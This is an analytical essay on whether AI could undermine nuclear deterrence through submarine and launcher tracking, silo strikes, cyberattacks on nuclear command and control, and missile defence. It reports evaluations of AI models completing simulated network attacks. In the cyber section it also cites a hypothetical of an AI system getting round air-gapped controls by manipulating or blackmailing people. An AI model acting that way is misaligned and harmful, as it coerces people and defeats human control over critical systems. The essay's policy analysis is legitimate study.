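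Stefanick expects missile submarines to remain a reliable means of retaliation for the next 20 years and beyond, because new technology will help defenders sooner and more cheaply than it helps attackers. He disagrees with forecasts that submarines will probably become detectable, but part of that disagreement is about dates, since 20 years from his paper is 2045. Those forecasts also concern detection, and an attacker that can probably detect submarines may still be unable to track all of them at once. If it had an 80% chance of tracking each of five submarines, and the chances were independent, it would track all five only about a third of the time. Stefanick's forecast is better supported for the period it covers, because he works through what each sensor would have to do and how a defender could respond, but it offers less guidance about the 2050s.

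Pimpale's argument challenges Stefanick's because it concerns cost. Stefanick's discussion of AI deals with neural networks that process signals, and he dismisses some schemes as too expensive. At a hypothetical price of $10 million each, 100,000 underwater drones would cost $1 trillion. The tenfold fall in costs that Pimpale expects would reduce that to $100 billion, which a superpower could afford.

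Cheaper hardware would leave the other problems unsolved. The drones would still have to signal to each other without alerting the submarine, lidar would need clear skies, and radar would need a visible wake. The weaker side could also add false targets cheaply, without AI, by using decoys that play a recording. Pimpale's plan therefore needs better physical sensors as well as lower prices. He may be right that AI will help invent those sensors, but nothing published so far shows one that could follow a slow, deep submarine across an ocean.

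All of this evidence is public, so it may not show whether a navy has learned to track its rival's submarines, which that navy would try hard to keep secret. A very fast advance might also give one state an advantage until others could respond, a possibility Winter-Levy does not rule out.

Britain would be the most exposed to such a breakthrough, because an attacker would have to track only the one boat on patrol and destroy the rest in port. An attacker that found every Russian or Chinese submarine at sea would still face those countries' land-based missiles.

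## Finding mobile missiles and destroying silos

Land-based missiles confront an attacker with two different problems: finding the mobile launchers, and destroying every silo before the missile inside leaves.

### What it takes to hit a mobile launcher

To destroy a mobile launcher, an attacker must detect a vehicle, identify it as a launcher rather than a fuel tanker or a decoy, track it, and hit it before it moves away. If each of these four steps succeeded 90% of the time, the attacker would destroy only about 66 of 100 launchers.

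The last step is to hit the launcher before it gets away. An intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to arrive, so a launcher that set off at 40 km an hour when the missile was fired could be 20 km away by then. If the launcher had to stay on a single road but could drive in either direction, the attacker would have to cover 40 km of road, and every junction would add more.

The political scientist Daryl Press notes that American nuclear missiles generally do not rely on outside signals for guidance, partly because an enemy might corrupt the signals. His *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change* (2023) implies that such a missile cannot follow a launcher that drives away after the missile is in the air, however well satellites are tracking the launcher. The attacker could fire enough warheads to cover the whole area where the launcher might be, but this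 would use up its warheads quickly. It could also send aircraft to watch the launcher and attack immediately, but the aircraft would have to survive over enemy territory.

### The hunt for Iraqi Scuds

During the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq fired Scud missiles at Israel and Saudi Arabia from mobile launchers. The United States flew about 1,500 sorties against the launchers and could not confirm that it had destroyed any. There may have been unconfirmed losses, but the campaign is still the usual baseline for how hard it is to hunt mobile missiles.

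Long and Green (2015), in *Stalking the Secure Second Strike*, think the 1991 hunt for Iraqi Scuds is a poor guide to a hunt for nuclear missiles. American intelligence had barely studied the Scud force before the war and had not identified its hiding places or launch sites. A Scud weighs less than half as much as the Soviet SS-25, a mobile intercontinental missile, so it was easier to move and hide. The Scuds carried conventional warheads, so pilots took fewer risks than they would have to stop a nuclear attack on their own country. The pilots were also dropping conventional bombs, which have to land much closer to the target than a nuclear weapon does.

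Long and Green's other reason is less convincing. Iraq sent orders to its launchers by landline or courier, which left few radio signals to intercept. They doubt that a nuclear state would do the same, because orders would arrive slowly and crews might need authority to fire on their own. But a government that expected a disarming strike might accept those drawbacks for a few weeks.

Mobile launchers may have been more vulnerable in more recent fighting. 38 North's *Eight Lessons for North Korea's Nuclear and Missile Forces* (2026), which draws on the conflict in Iran, describes dispersed and camouflaged launchers as historically "highly survivable", even when the enemy controls the air. But one of its lessons is that North Korea should do more to protect its mobile missiles.

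### How the United States tracked Soviet launchers

The Soviet Union deployed the SS-25 in 1985. That July, a presidential directive ordered an urgent programme to enable American forces to attack mobile targets. According to a declassified history of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, the aim was to be able to destroy at least 50–75% of the Soviet force.

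Long and Green describe two main efforts, the first of which was to intercept radio signals. A mobile missile usually travels with a command vehicle, a fuel tanker, a supply vehicle and guards, and they may all need to talk to each other or to headquarters. Satellites alone could locate a transmitter only to within an area several kilometres across. But by listening for months or years, analysts could learn which sites the convoys used, and they could rule out the many roads that couldn't carry such a heavy missile.

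The second effort was a stealth drone meant to fly over Soviet territory and watch the launchers continuously. It was extremely expensive, and the United States cancelled it when the Cold War ended. Some of its technology was used in later projects, and Long and Green regard the RQ-170, another stealth drone that became publicly known in 2009, as its descendant. The RQ-170 flew over Iran and Pakistan undetected, though one crashed in Iran in 2011.

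The Air Force also worked on aiming its missiles faster. A 1988 analysis found that new procedures could cut the time to retarget ten missiles to just under 12 minutes.

How well all this worked is still secret. The NSA history has two pages on mobile missiles, but censors removed all the text. Some of the remaining evidence is second-hand. For example, a Russian officer cited Western press reports that interception had revealed the positions of Soviet rail-mobile missiles. Long and Green show that the United States tried much harder than most analysts had assumed, and probably had some success. They take no position on whether an American first strike would have worked.

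The 50–75% target was also far short of disarmament. Against 100 launchers, meeting it would have left between 25 and 50 able to fire.

### What machine vision adds

*The New Era of Counterforce* (Lieber and Press, 2017) argues that technology is making it harder for states to hide and protect their nuclear weapons. Drones, ground sensors and radar satellites now supplement the photographs that Cold War planners relied on. These sensors collect far more data than people can examine. *NC3 and Crisis Instability* (Press, 2019) lists AI that sifts the data and helps identify targets as one of the trends eroding the protection that mobility once gave nuclear weapons.

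Machine vision is software that recognises objects in images. Developers train it on labelled pictures of launchers and other vehicles, and it scores each object in a new image by how much it resembles a launcher. It can check every image as it arrives, compare it with earlier ones of the same place, and direct a drone or a higher-resolution satellite to anything suspicious. The main benefit is speed, because a vehicle that moves every hour will have left by the time an analyst looks at an image six hours later.

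In Ukraine, similar software has helped drones stay on a target that a pilot had already chosen. Searching a whole country for missile launchers is harder, because the software has to reject huge numbers of harmless vehicles. Militaries do not publish how well their systems do this. Scores on public image collections would be a poor guide to their performance, since few of those images show launchers hidden by a trained crew.

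Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, agree that machine learning could in principle help find and track launchers, but caution that a disarming strike would need the results in real time. They also warn that an enemy can feed neural networks deceptive data that the networks misidentify with high confidence. Researchers have since used a printed pattern on a car's roof to hide the car from software that analyses aerial images. Press answers that AI is good at finding subtle patterns in noise and will improve as it trains on more data. He may be right about accidental noise, but an enemy trying to deceive the software can change its methods whenever the software learns to recognise them.

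### Why most alerts could be false

Even very accurate software would raise many false alarms, because mobile launchers are rare. Suppose a country has 100 launchers among a million vehicles, and the software detects 99% of the launchers and wrongly flags 0.1% of the other vehicles. It would flag 99 launchers and about 1,000 other vehicles.

Suppose a detector has a 99% chance of spotting each of a country's 100 mobile launchers, and one search of the whole country also flags about 1,000 other vehicles. On average it would flag 99 launchers, so only about 9% of its alerts would be real. An attacker that fired one warhead at each alert would need about 1,100, more than 60% of the warheads the United States has deployed. The chance that the search had detected all 100 launchers would be only 37% (0.99¹⁰⁰).

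A second look could remove most of the false alarms. If the errors in the two looks were independent, and the attacker acted only on vehicles flagged both times, about 98 launchers and one other vehicle would remain. But errors are often correlated, since the same tanker may resemble a launcher in every image, and a good decoy is built to do so. The table shows what happens if 100 of the 1,000 false alarms come from objects that the software mistakes for launchers every time.

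| Search | Launchers flagged | False alarms | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One look | 99 | 1,000 | 9% |
| Two looks, independent errors | 98 | 1 | 99% |
| Two looks, 100 permanent look-alikes | 98 | 101 | 49% |
| Three looks, 100 permanent look-alikes | 97 | 100 | 49% |

If the false alarms come from objects that always look like launchers, a third look eliminates almost none of them and loses another real launcher. The same launchers can also be missed on every look. If ten of the 100 launchers are in tunnels, repeated satellite images will never reveal more than 90.

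The attacker would do better to use a different kind of sensor for the second look, since a tanker that resembles a launcher on radar will not send a missile crew's radio messages. Press similarly argues that analysts should judge systems of sensors rather than each technology separately. But the attacker would still have to establish that both reports describe the same vehicle, which is hard if they arrive an hour apart and the vehicle is on a busy road.

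### Tunnels, decoys and predictable satellites

The simplest countermeasure is for crews to wait in a tunnel and move only when no satellite is overhead, since most satellites follow predictable orbits. In a 25-minute gap between satellite passes, a launcher travelling at 40 km an hour could cover nearly 17 km and might reach another tunnel. Adding satellites shortens the gaps. Drones are harder to plan around because their routes can change.

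Radar satellites, which work through cloud, are the most promising for this search. Some radars make images of stationary objects, while others detect vehicles by their movement and cannot detect them once they stop. According to the Congressional Budget Office, the Space Radar constellation that the US government proposed in the 2000s would have done both. The government cancelled the project in 2008 but has since returned to the idea of tracking vehicles from orbit.

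In *Tracking Chinese Strategic Mobile Missiles*, Li examined whether Space Radar could have followed China's DF-31 missiles. He doubted it could do so continuously if China took fairly simple countermeasures. But he did not consider the missiles safe, because the United States had so many warheads to use against them.

The most detailed public study of finding mobile missiles is MacDonald's *Hide and Seek*, a 2021 doctoral thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. MacDonald designed several satellite constellations and simulated how often each would detect a launcher. He also modelled how uncertain an attacker would be about each launcher's position, and how many weapons the attacker would need to cover the places where the launcher might be. He found that tracking launchers well enough for an attack would take at least 50 satellites and cost a few hundred billion dollars in total.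 He concluded that such a system was unlikely to seriously threaten mobile missiles, because countermeasures were cheap or already available.

Price now looks like a bigger obstacle than the number of satellites. Companies already operate dozens of small radar satellites, although these mostly take images and aren't designed to track vehicles continuously. MacDonald's figures imply that each satellite in the smallest constellation would cost several billion dollars. If AI cut the cost of military hardware tenfold, as Pimpale expects, the whole system would cost a few tens of billions, which a superpower could easily afford. Tunnels, decoys and jamming could still make it less effective.

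Long and Green object that Li considered only radar satellites and left out drones, ground sensors and intercepted signals. The same objection applies to MacDonald. His study is good evidence that radar satellites alone would not be enough, but it does not rule out a combination of sensors. Lieber and Press, who are among the most confident that hiding is getting harder, still wrote in the Belfer Center's *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age* that finding mobile forces "remains a major challenge".

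### North Korea compared with China and Russia

North Korea is the easiest of the three countries to search. It covers about 120,000 square kilometres, while China is about 80 times as large and Russia more than 140 times. Its air defences are weak, and American drones and other aircraft can watch much of its territory from the sea or South Korea.

Lieber and Press used North Korea as their test case. They mapped how much of its road network remote sensors, including radar satellites, could cover, and concluded that its mobile missiles were vulnerable. But covering a road only means that a sensor could observe it. An attacker would still have to recognise a launcher there and hit it in time. In *Article Review 88* (2017), the political scientist Jan Ludvik says readers could get an exaggerated impression of the danger to mobile missiles. He points out that Lieber and Press acknowledge in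 a footnote that their result does not carry over directly to countries as large as China and Russia.

North Korea has also prepared for such a hunt. The Center for Strategic and International Studies estimates that the country has about 15 to 20 undisclosed missile bases and support sites, according to Asia Business Daily's *US CSIS Detects Improvements at North Korea Missile Base Facilities*. Live Science's *Satellite Images Reveal North Korea's Missile Program Is Very Much Alive* reports that the missiles sit on trucks in tunnels, ready to scatter onto the roads if war begins. The country's supply of large launchers was once limited by the few logging vehicles it had bought from China, but the Heritage Foundation's *2026 Index of US Military Strength* (2026) reports that North Korea now says it can build its own. Lieber himself told Inside Science that whatever the United States developed,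 "the North Koreans will have their own countermeasures".

An attacker would have its best chance before the launchers scattered. Most mobile launchers spend much of their time at base, where they are almost as easy to find as silos, so a surprise attack on known bases might destroy many of them without any tracking. That chance would shrink as launchers scattered during a crisis, when a leader would be most likely to consider a first strike. In North Korea's case, the attacker would also have to find the bases it did not know about.

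In China and Russia, an attacker would have to search far more territory and face much stronger air defences. Long and Green suggest that stealth drones might still reach western and central China by avoiding the best-defended areas. Even if the drones succeeded, the attacker would also have to destroy hundreds of silos.

### How accuracy made silos vulnerable

For most of the Cold War, a silo was good protection because few missiles were accurate enough to destroy it. Lieber and Press calculate that a warhead from an American submarine had about a 9% chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and about a 90% chance in 2017. On those figures, an attack on 200 silos with one warhead for each would have destroyed about 18 in 1985 and about 180 in 2017.

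American land-based missiles were already more accurate, so they gained less. Press estimates that two of their warheads had about a 79% chance of destroying a Russian silo in 1985 and have about a 96% chance today. These estimates come from models with assumed values for silo strength and missile performance. Most of the improvement came from better guidance and owed little to modern AI.

Two warheads per silo used to be the practical limit because the first to explode could destroy or deflect the next, a problem known as fratricide. Press argues that greater accuracy has made three or more per silo feasible. He considers this a neglected change that makes it possible, for the first time since the 1950s, to destroy a large arsenal completely.

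Small differences in warhead reliability determine whether an attacker could count on that. If each pair of warheads had a 96% chance of destroying its silo, about eight of 200 silos would survive. Adding a third warhead per silo, with the same 80% chance of success as each of the first two, would reduce the expected number of survivors to 1.6, but the chance of destroying all 200 would still be only about 20%. If each warhead had a 90% chance of success, three per silo would destroy all 200 about 82% of the time. These calculations assume that warheads fail independently. A fault shared by many missiles would leave far more silos intact, and nobody has tested hundreds of missiles in a simultaneous attack.

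Attacking each of China's roughly 320 new silos with three warheads, whether or not the silos hold missiles, would take about 960 warheads, more than half of those the United States has deployed.

Lieber and Press also argue that accuracy could make a first strike much less deadly to civilians. An accurate weapon can destroy a silo with a smaller explosion, far enough above the ground to produce little fallout. According to Ludvik, their analysis shows that far fewer civilians would probably die. Press expects accurate conventional weapons to replace nuclear ones against some of these targets, and Ludvik notes that governments that considered such strikes strongly preferred conventional weapons.

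A leader who would refuse to kill millions of people might be more willing to order a strike of this kind. But the low estimate covers only deaths from the attack itself, and it depends on the attacker using its smaller weapons and knowing exactly where the targets are. If the attacker had to cover long stretches of road with nuclear explosions to destroy mobile launchers, many more people would die. If even one missile survived and reached a city, it could kill more people than the first strike.

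### Launching before the warheads land

Accuracy does not help an attacker if the victim launches on warning, because the attacker then destroys only empty silos. During the 1960s, Soviet forces went from needing hours to launch to being able to launch within minutes in a crisis, according to Long and Green.

The Pentagon thinks an alert could reach China's commanders four minutes after an attacker launches its missiles. If the missiles took 30 minutes to arrive, the commanders would have 26 minutes to decide, send the order and launch their own. A missile fired from a submarine near the coast might take only 12 minutes, which would leave them eight.

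Striking the silos first would give the victim a reason to scatter its mobile launchers. The attacker cannot easily avoid this problem by starting with the launchers. Press points out that hunting them may take time, which would warn the victim that a broader attack was under way. The attacker would therefore have to find nearly all the launchers in advance without being noticed, and then hit everything at once.

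Press thinks that launch on warning is dangerous and that a state can build a reliable deterrent without it by combining mobile missiles with hardened ones. A state that does rely on launch on warning also needs its launch order to reach the crews in time.

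## Cyberattack on nuclear command and communications

A missile that survives a first strike can't be used to retaliate unless its crew receives a launch order. An attacker could therefore target nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the system that connects a country's leaders to its weapons, instead of the weapons themselves. It could try to block the launch order, or blind the warning sensors so that leaders don't realise in time that they need to give one. This way of defeating a deterrent depends on software more than any other, so AI could make a difference before any new factories are built.

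Lindsay (2019) argues in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Weapons* that nuclear weapons deter only if technology and organisations link the warheads and warning satellites to political leaders and military commanders, because a threat to use the weapons is not credible otherwise. For decades, people have worried that hackers could break these links. Hays (2026) writes in *On the Precipice* that President Reagan reportedly asked his advisers pointed questions about this risk after watching *WarGames*, a 1983 film in which a teenager breaks into a military computer and nearly starts a nuclear war.

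### What the system has to do

Hays, following the Pentagon's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, lists five functions of American NC3: detecting an attack and identifying its type, adapting nuclear plans, connecting the president with advisers, getting the president's orders to the crews, and managing the forces.

The system also has to satisfy what planners call the always/never rule. The weapons must always work when the president orders their use, and nobody must ever be able to use them without that order. These aims conflict to some extent, because extra checks on a launch order make unauthorised use less likely but also create more ways for a genuine order to fail.

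No public source gives an exact count of the systems involved. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) reports an estimate of 250 on the ground, in the air and in space, while Lalwani told 80,000 Hours that there were more than 150. The systems include infrared satellites that detect missile launches, ground radars, nuclear explosion sensors, and fixed and mobile command posts.

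Many of these systems are deliberately redundant. Some command bunkers are about 700 metres underground, deep enough to survive a direct hit from a large nuclear weapon, and aircraft can also serve as command posts. Winter-Levy adds that the separate networks run on different frequencies and use different software, if they use digital technology at all.

Redundancy helps because the attacker has to block every channel that could carry the order. If the attacker has an independent probability p of blocking each of n channels, the probability of blocking all of them is pⁿ. The table uses invented values of p.

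| Chance of blocking each channel | One channel | Three channels | Five channels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 22% | 8% |
| 90% | 90% | 73% | 59% |
| 99% | 99% | 97% | 95% |

If channels failed independently, an attacker that could block any one of them 60% of the time would stop an order sent over five only 8% of the time. But real channels may share a flawed component, and one attack on it might block all five. A state therefore gains more from building its channels differently than from adding copies of the same one.

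### When leaders cannot give the order

Nuclear states have also prepared for the possibility that no order comes. Each British missile submarine carries a "letter of last resort" from the prime minister, which the commander opens after concluding that a nuclear attack has destroyed the country. The letter may contain an order to retaliate. An attacker that cut every link between London and the submarine on patrol would still face the threat of the submarine's 40 or so warheads. Cutting the links might even provoke the retaliation the attacker was trying to prevent, if the commander took a long silence as evidence that Britain had been destroyed.

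The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand, for a similar purpose, and Russia reportedly still uses it. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that it was designed to retaliate automatically if it determined that an attack had destroyed the national leadership. But Pimpale writes in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* that it only transferred launch authority to people in a bunker, who could then decide whether to fire. He cites an interview with a retired Soviet general, who said that planners had briefly considered a fully automatic system but rejected it because of the risk of accidental war.

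Pimpale's version is better supported because it relies on the account of someone who served in the Soviet forces. In either version, cutting Moscow off from its missiles might not prevent retaliation.

Past American presidents delegated some of their nuclear authority to military commanders in advance. The details are secret, including who might have such authority today, so an attacker could not be sure how many people it would have to cut off. Delegation makes it more likely that a state can retaliate, but it increases the number of people who could start a nuclear war by mistake.

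### How well AI can attack a network

AI models have become much better at attacking computer networks. In 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on a simulated 32-step network attack. The model completed the whole attack in three of ten runs, and a later version completed it in six of ten.

Ten runs are too few to show how much the later version had improved. If the two versions were equally good, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about 37% of the time. The stronger finding is that a model could complete such a long attack at all. Small gains in reliability can make a large difference to long attacks. If all 32 steps were equally hard and one failure ended the run, a 30% success rate would require the model to get each step right about 96% of the time, and a 60% success rate would require just over 98%.

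In September 2026 OpenAI said GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the company's Critical level for cyber capability. Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, a model reaches that level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a general goal. The rating is OpenAI's assessment of its own model.

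### Why these results do not carry over to nuclear command

Neither result concerns nuclear command systems, which differ from ordinary networks in several ways. Many command systems have an "air gap", meaning they are not connected to the internet. This protection is strong, but Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges and became public in 2010, reached computers that were not online.

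Much of the equipment is also old and built for one purpose. Models learn largely from published code and documents, and there is little of either about a military system that only one government has used. Hays writes that many American components used analogue technology, which has no software to attack, and that the Pentagon is only now replacing them with digital equipment. Old equipment is not always safe, though, because some of it runs old software that Pimpale thinks almost certainly contains many flaws.

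Launching nuclear weapons also depends on people. Crews have to authenticate an order before they act on it, and officers who lose one communications link can try another or follow standing instructions. An attacker that understood every machine perfectly would still have to predict how these people would behave in a nuclear crisis.

The hardest difference to overcome is that attackers can't rehearse on the real target. Testers can reset a simulated network after each failure and try again. But Winter-Levy points out that testing malware on a rival's command system might look like the start of a first strike, so the attacker would have to practise on a model of it. The model would be only as good as the attacker's knowledge of some of the world's most secret networks. An AI system might succeed in every practice run because the model left out a backup its builders didn't know about.

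A cyberattack meant to support a nuclear first strike must also be much more reliable than a criminal one. A criminal who breaks into six networks out of ten has done well, but a leader who ordered a first strike with a four-in-ten chance that the cyberattack would fail would be risking the country's largest cities.

These points are stronger evidence that an attacker couldn't shut down NC3 completely than that an attacker couldn't get in at all. Shanahan (2025), a retired US general, points out in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* that the Air Force alone owns over 100 separate NC3 systems, and that a "staggering number" of other networks, sensors and platforms feed into them or could do so. Even an isolated command system needs information from outside, so an attacker might affect what leaders believe without reaching the system that carries their orders.

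### The "splendid first cyber strike"

Mitre's example of a wonder weapon is a "splendid first cyber strike", his and Predd's term for a cyberattack that the victim cannot answer in kind. In his Senate testimony he also asked what the government would do if an AI company announced a model equivalent to a million programmers, each as capable as the top 1% of human programmers.

A cyberattack that destroyed a nuclear power's every means of cyber retaliation would not disarm it, because it could still retaliate with nuclear missiles. To remove that threat, the attacker would also have to disable a separate and better-protected set of systems. A million excellent programmers would probably find flaws much faster than today's attackers do, but they would still lack the secret designs needed to build a realistic model of those systems to practice on.

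In his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, Fearon gives two replies to the idea of an AI-enabled attack on NC3. The first is that the defender can isolate its systems more tightly. He accepts that the isolation cannot be complete, since submarines and mobile launchers have to receive orders by radio or some other signal. But he expects that states could protect those links by combining strong encryption with random codes known only to the sender and the receiver. The codes would be printed on paper and kept in a safe, so an AI system that broke into a computer would not find them.

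Fearon also considers an AI system that gets around the air gap by manipulating or blackmailing the people inside it. He says he does not know what a state could do about that. He doubts that nuclear weapons would be among the top five problems in such a world, because the same system could presumably control a country's leaders.

He also replies that the disruption would be temporary, so it would have to accompany some other attack. Malware damage to the missiles or submarines themselves might last longer, but he expects the victim could repair or replace those too.

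Fearon's second reply is convincing for a cyberattack on its own, but less so for one that accompanies a nuclear strike, because even half an hour of disruption might give the attacker time to strike the forces themselves. But the disruption would have to begin at the right moment and last until the final warhead had landed.

### Doubt and delay

Pimpale thinks an attacker probably couldn't hack a launch-on-warning system outright, but argues that AI could find flaws that let the attacker confuse the system, delay it or make its operators less confident in what it reports. This claim is too narrow to support the idea of a splendid cyber strike.

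He reasons that launch on warning is a sequence of steps. Sensors have to detect the attack, the data has to reach the leaders, the leaders have to decide, the order has to reach the crews, and the crews have to launch. A delay at any step leaves less time for the later ones, so an attacker that wants only a delay can succeed without disabling everything.

How much a delay matters depends on where the missiles come from. China's commanders might have 26 minutes to respond to missiles from another continent, and a ten-minute delay would leave them 16. If a submarine fired from near the coast, they might have only eight minutes, and the same delay would leave them no time to respond. Pimpale's rough guess is that an attack on a country's leaders would delay its response by about ten minutes while launch authority passed to somebody else. He gives no comparable figure for a cyberattack, which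 he describes as the hardest of these methods to guarantee.

The delay would also matter more to some countries than to others. An American official said in 1997 that US policy was to confirm actual nuclear explosions before retaliating, and Pimpale thinks this is very likely still true. A state that plans to absorb the first strike in this way loses less when an attacker blinds its warning satellites than a state that relies on launching its silo-based missiles early. Neither kind of delay would help an attacker much against a submarine on patrol, because the submarine can wait before retaliating.

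Past false alarms suggest that leaders and officers hesitate when they doubt a warning. In 1983 a Soviet satellite system registered sunlight reflected off clouds as a missile launch, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm. In 1980, by Pimpale's account, a caller told President Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, in the middle of the night that hundreds of missiles were on their way. Brzezinski was about a minute from telephoning the president when he learned in a second call that it was a mistake.

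An attacker could take only limited encouragement from these cases, because all the warnings were false and other evidence soon contradicted them. In a real attack, different sensors would keep detecting missiles, and then the first warheads would explode. Leaders who suspected that an enemy was interfering with their computers might also take the interference as a sign of attack.

Shanahan warns that an adversary could fabricate audio or video of senior leaders, or use language models to produce disinformation that distorts the signs analysts look for. He also worries about automation bias, the tendency to trust machines too much, which may be worst when people are short of time. In 2024 the American and Chinese presidents agreed that people must control launch decisions, and in 2025 Shanahan saw no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into NC3. But he expects AI in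 neighbouring systems to influence what the people making those decisions believe, sometimes without their knowing it.

Doubt would affect the attacker too. Fearon notes that when cyber intrusions are common, a military that sees something go wrong cannot tell whether an enemy or its own error caused it. That should make leaders on both sides less confident in any complicated operation, and a disarming strike would be about the most complicated a military could attempt. He thinks this might slightly favor peace if both sides were equally exposed. But a side that could remove every intruder from its own systems while disabling its rival's systems would have a large advantage, at least for a while.

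### What happens when a state finds an intruder

A wartime cyberattack on NC3 would probably require the attacker to gain access beforehand and keep it. Winter-Levy points out that the longer an attacker keeps such access, the more likely the defender is to find it. Spies also want access to these systems, to learn how a rival would respond in a crisis, so an engineer who discovers an intruder may be unable to tell whether it came to collect information or to block a launch order later. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance (2025)* lists the difficulty of signalling intent as a feature of cyber conflict.

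A government that found one intrusion would have to wonder how many others it had missed. In peacetime it might repair the flaw and complain in private, but in a crisis it might suspect that a first strike was close and put its forces on alert, sending submarines to sea and moving launchers out of their bases. An attacker that depended on surprise could lose its best chance because its rival had noticed the preparations.

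A government that found an intruder in its nuclear command network might decide to launch its weapons while it still could, even if the intruder had only been spying. The overlap between nuclear and conventional networks adds to this risk. A state that broke into a military network to gain an advantage in a conventional war might not know that nuclear forces relied on the same network, and its rival might not believe that the state was unaware of this.

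### How AI helps the defender

AI models that can find flaws for attackers can also find them for a system's owner, who can then fix them. In ChinaTalk's *Richard Danzig on AI and Cyber*, an interview recorded in July 2025, the former US Navy secretary says the first to use a new model gains a "significant but perishable" advantage. A state could use that lead to secure its own systems before rivals can attack them, which would make it much safer, or to plant malware in rivals' systems, which may deter them from attacking.

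Danzig leaves open whether attack or defence will benefit more in the long run. For NC3, the defender has a clear advantage because it owns the system. It has the designs and the software, and can use an AI model to examine an exact copy for months, while the attacker must work from whatever its spies have stolen. The defender can also remove a component that is too hard to secure, or keep an older backup that works differently.

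Repairs may be slow, however. The owner of an ordinary website can install a fix within hours, but nuclear command equipment has to meet the always/never rule, and engineers need to check that a fix doesn't break anything else. Hays writes that several organisations share responsibility for modernising American NC3, which makes it harder to set priorities and fit the new parts together. A model that found a thousand flaws in a week could leave these organisations with years of work.

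The move from analogue to digital equipment makes that work more urgent. Hays expects digital systems to be faster and more resilient but to have weaknesses the old ones lacked. The United States can use AI to look for those weaknesses before the new equipment enters service, when they are easiest to fix. A nuclear state with weaker AI would find fewer of them and might be safer keeping some of its old equipment.

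## Missile defence against a weakened retaliation

The United States has 44 interceptors in Alaska and California to defend against intercontinental missiles, according to the Atlantic Council's *Golden Dome needs a price tag and a clear objective to succeed*. Even if every interceptor destroyed a warhead, an attack with 400 warheads would still deliver 356. But if an American first strike had left the enemy only 20 warheads to retaliate with, the United States could fire two interceptors at each. A defence that would be almost useless against a full attack could therefore matter a great deal to a state that struck first.

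The attacker would also have the advantage of choosing when to strike, so it could move its ships into position and have every radar ready. If it had disrupted its rival's communications, the surviving crews might fire their missiles at different times, which would make the missiles easier to intercept.

### How many warheads would get through

If a defence stops each of n warheads independently with probability p, it stops all of them with probability pⁿ. On average, n(1 − p) warheads get through.

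| Warheads fired | Average number that land (90% interception) | Chance of stopping all (90%) | Average number that land (99% interception) | Chance of stopping all (99%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.5 | 59% | 0.05 | 95% |
| 10 | 1 | 35% | 0.1 | 90% |
| 50 | 5 | 0.5% | 0.5 | about 60% |
| 400 | 40 | almost zero | 4 | 2% |

Against 50 warheads, a defence with a 90% chance of intercepting each one would stop them all only about 0.5% of the time, and a defence with a 99% chance would do so about 60% of the time. To have a 90% chance of stopping all 50, a defence could miss only about one warhead in 475 on average.

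Firing more interceptors at a warhead helps if their failures are unrelated. Two interceptors that each have a 90% chance of hitting it would together have a 99% chance. But a decoy that fools one interceptor will probably fool the next.

If failures are related, for instance because the whole system depends on the same software, a defence that stops 90% of warheads on average might stop all of them nine times out of ten and none the tenth time. Its chance of stopping all 50 would then be 90%, compared with 0.5% if failures were independent, but it would have a 10% chance of letting all 50 through. A leader planning a first strike would badly want to know which kind of defence they had, but could find out only in a real attack.

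The closest thing to a real test of such a defence came in April 2024, when Iran fired about 120 ballistic missiles at Israel. The American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025), a revision of a 2022 study, discusses the attack. About half the missiles failed on their own, and Israel and its partners seem to have intercepted 60% to 80% of the rest. At an 80% interception rate, the chance of stopping all of ten warheads would be about 11%. The defenders also had advance warning from Iran and faced missiles flying at less than half the speed of an intercontinental one, which made interception easier.

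### Hitting the missile while its engines burn

An intercontinental missile's boost phase, when its engines are burning, lasts three to five minutes. The exhaust is easy to see, and the warheads and decoys are usually still on board, so one interceptor can stop them all.

Interceptors have little time to reach a missile. One based on land, at sea or on an aircraft typically has to be launched within about 500 km of the point where it will hit the missile, so it could not reach missiles launched from deep inside Russia or China. Even North Korean missiles would be hard to intercept. The solid-fuel Hwasong-18 burns for only about 170 seconds, and an interceptor would have to hit it within 145 seconds of launch to protect Boston. The American Physical Society panel found that no available position on land, at sea or in the air would be close enough if the missile were launched from the north-west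 or north-centre of North Korea.

### Why interceptors in space need such large numbers

Interceptors in low orbit can pass over any country but cannot stay there, because they circle the Earth while it turns beneath them. At any moment, nearly all of them are away from the country launching the missiles. The panel calculated how many interceptors the United States would need to be sure of having one within reach of each North Korean missile.

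| Missile | One missile, no time to decide | One missile, 30 seconds to decide | Ten missiles together, no time to decide | Ten missiles together, 30 seconds to decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hwasong-15 (liquid fuel, burns for 289 seconds) | 400 | 500 | 4,000 | 5,500 |
| Hwasong-18 (solid fuel, burns for about 170 seconds) | 1,600 | 3,600 | 16,000 | 36,000 |

Stopping a single North Korean solid-fuel missile would require at least 1,600 interceptors, even if they fired almost automatically. This estimate is optimistic because it assumes that every interceptor works, that North Korea uses no countermeasures, and that the United States leaves Alaska and some of its northern cities undefended.

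Defending against the solid-fuel missile takes four times as many interceptors because it burns out much sooner. The panel assumes that an interceptor has about 220 seconds to reach a Hwasong-15 but only about 120 seconds to reach a Hwasong-18. The shorter time roughly halves the distance the interceptor can cover, and therefore cuts the area it can protect to about a quarter.

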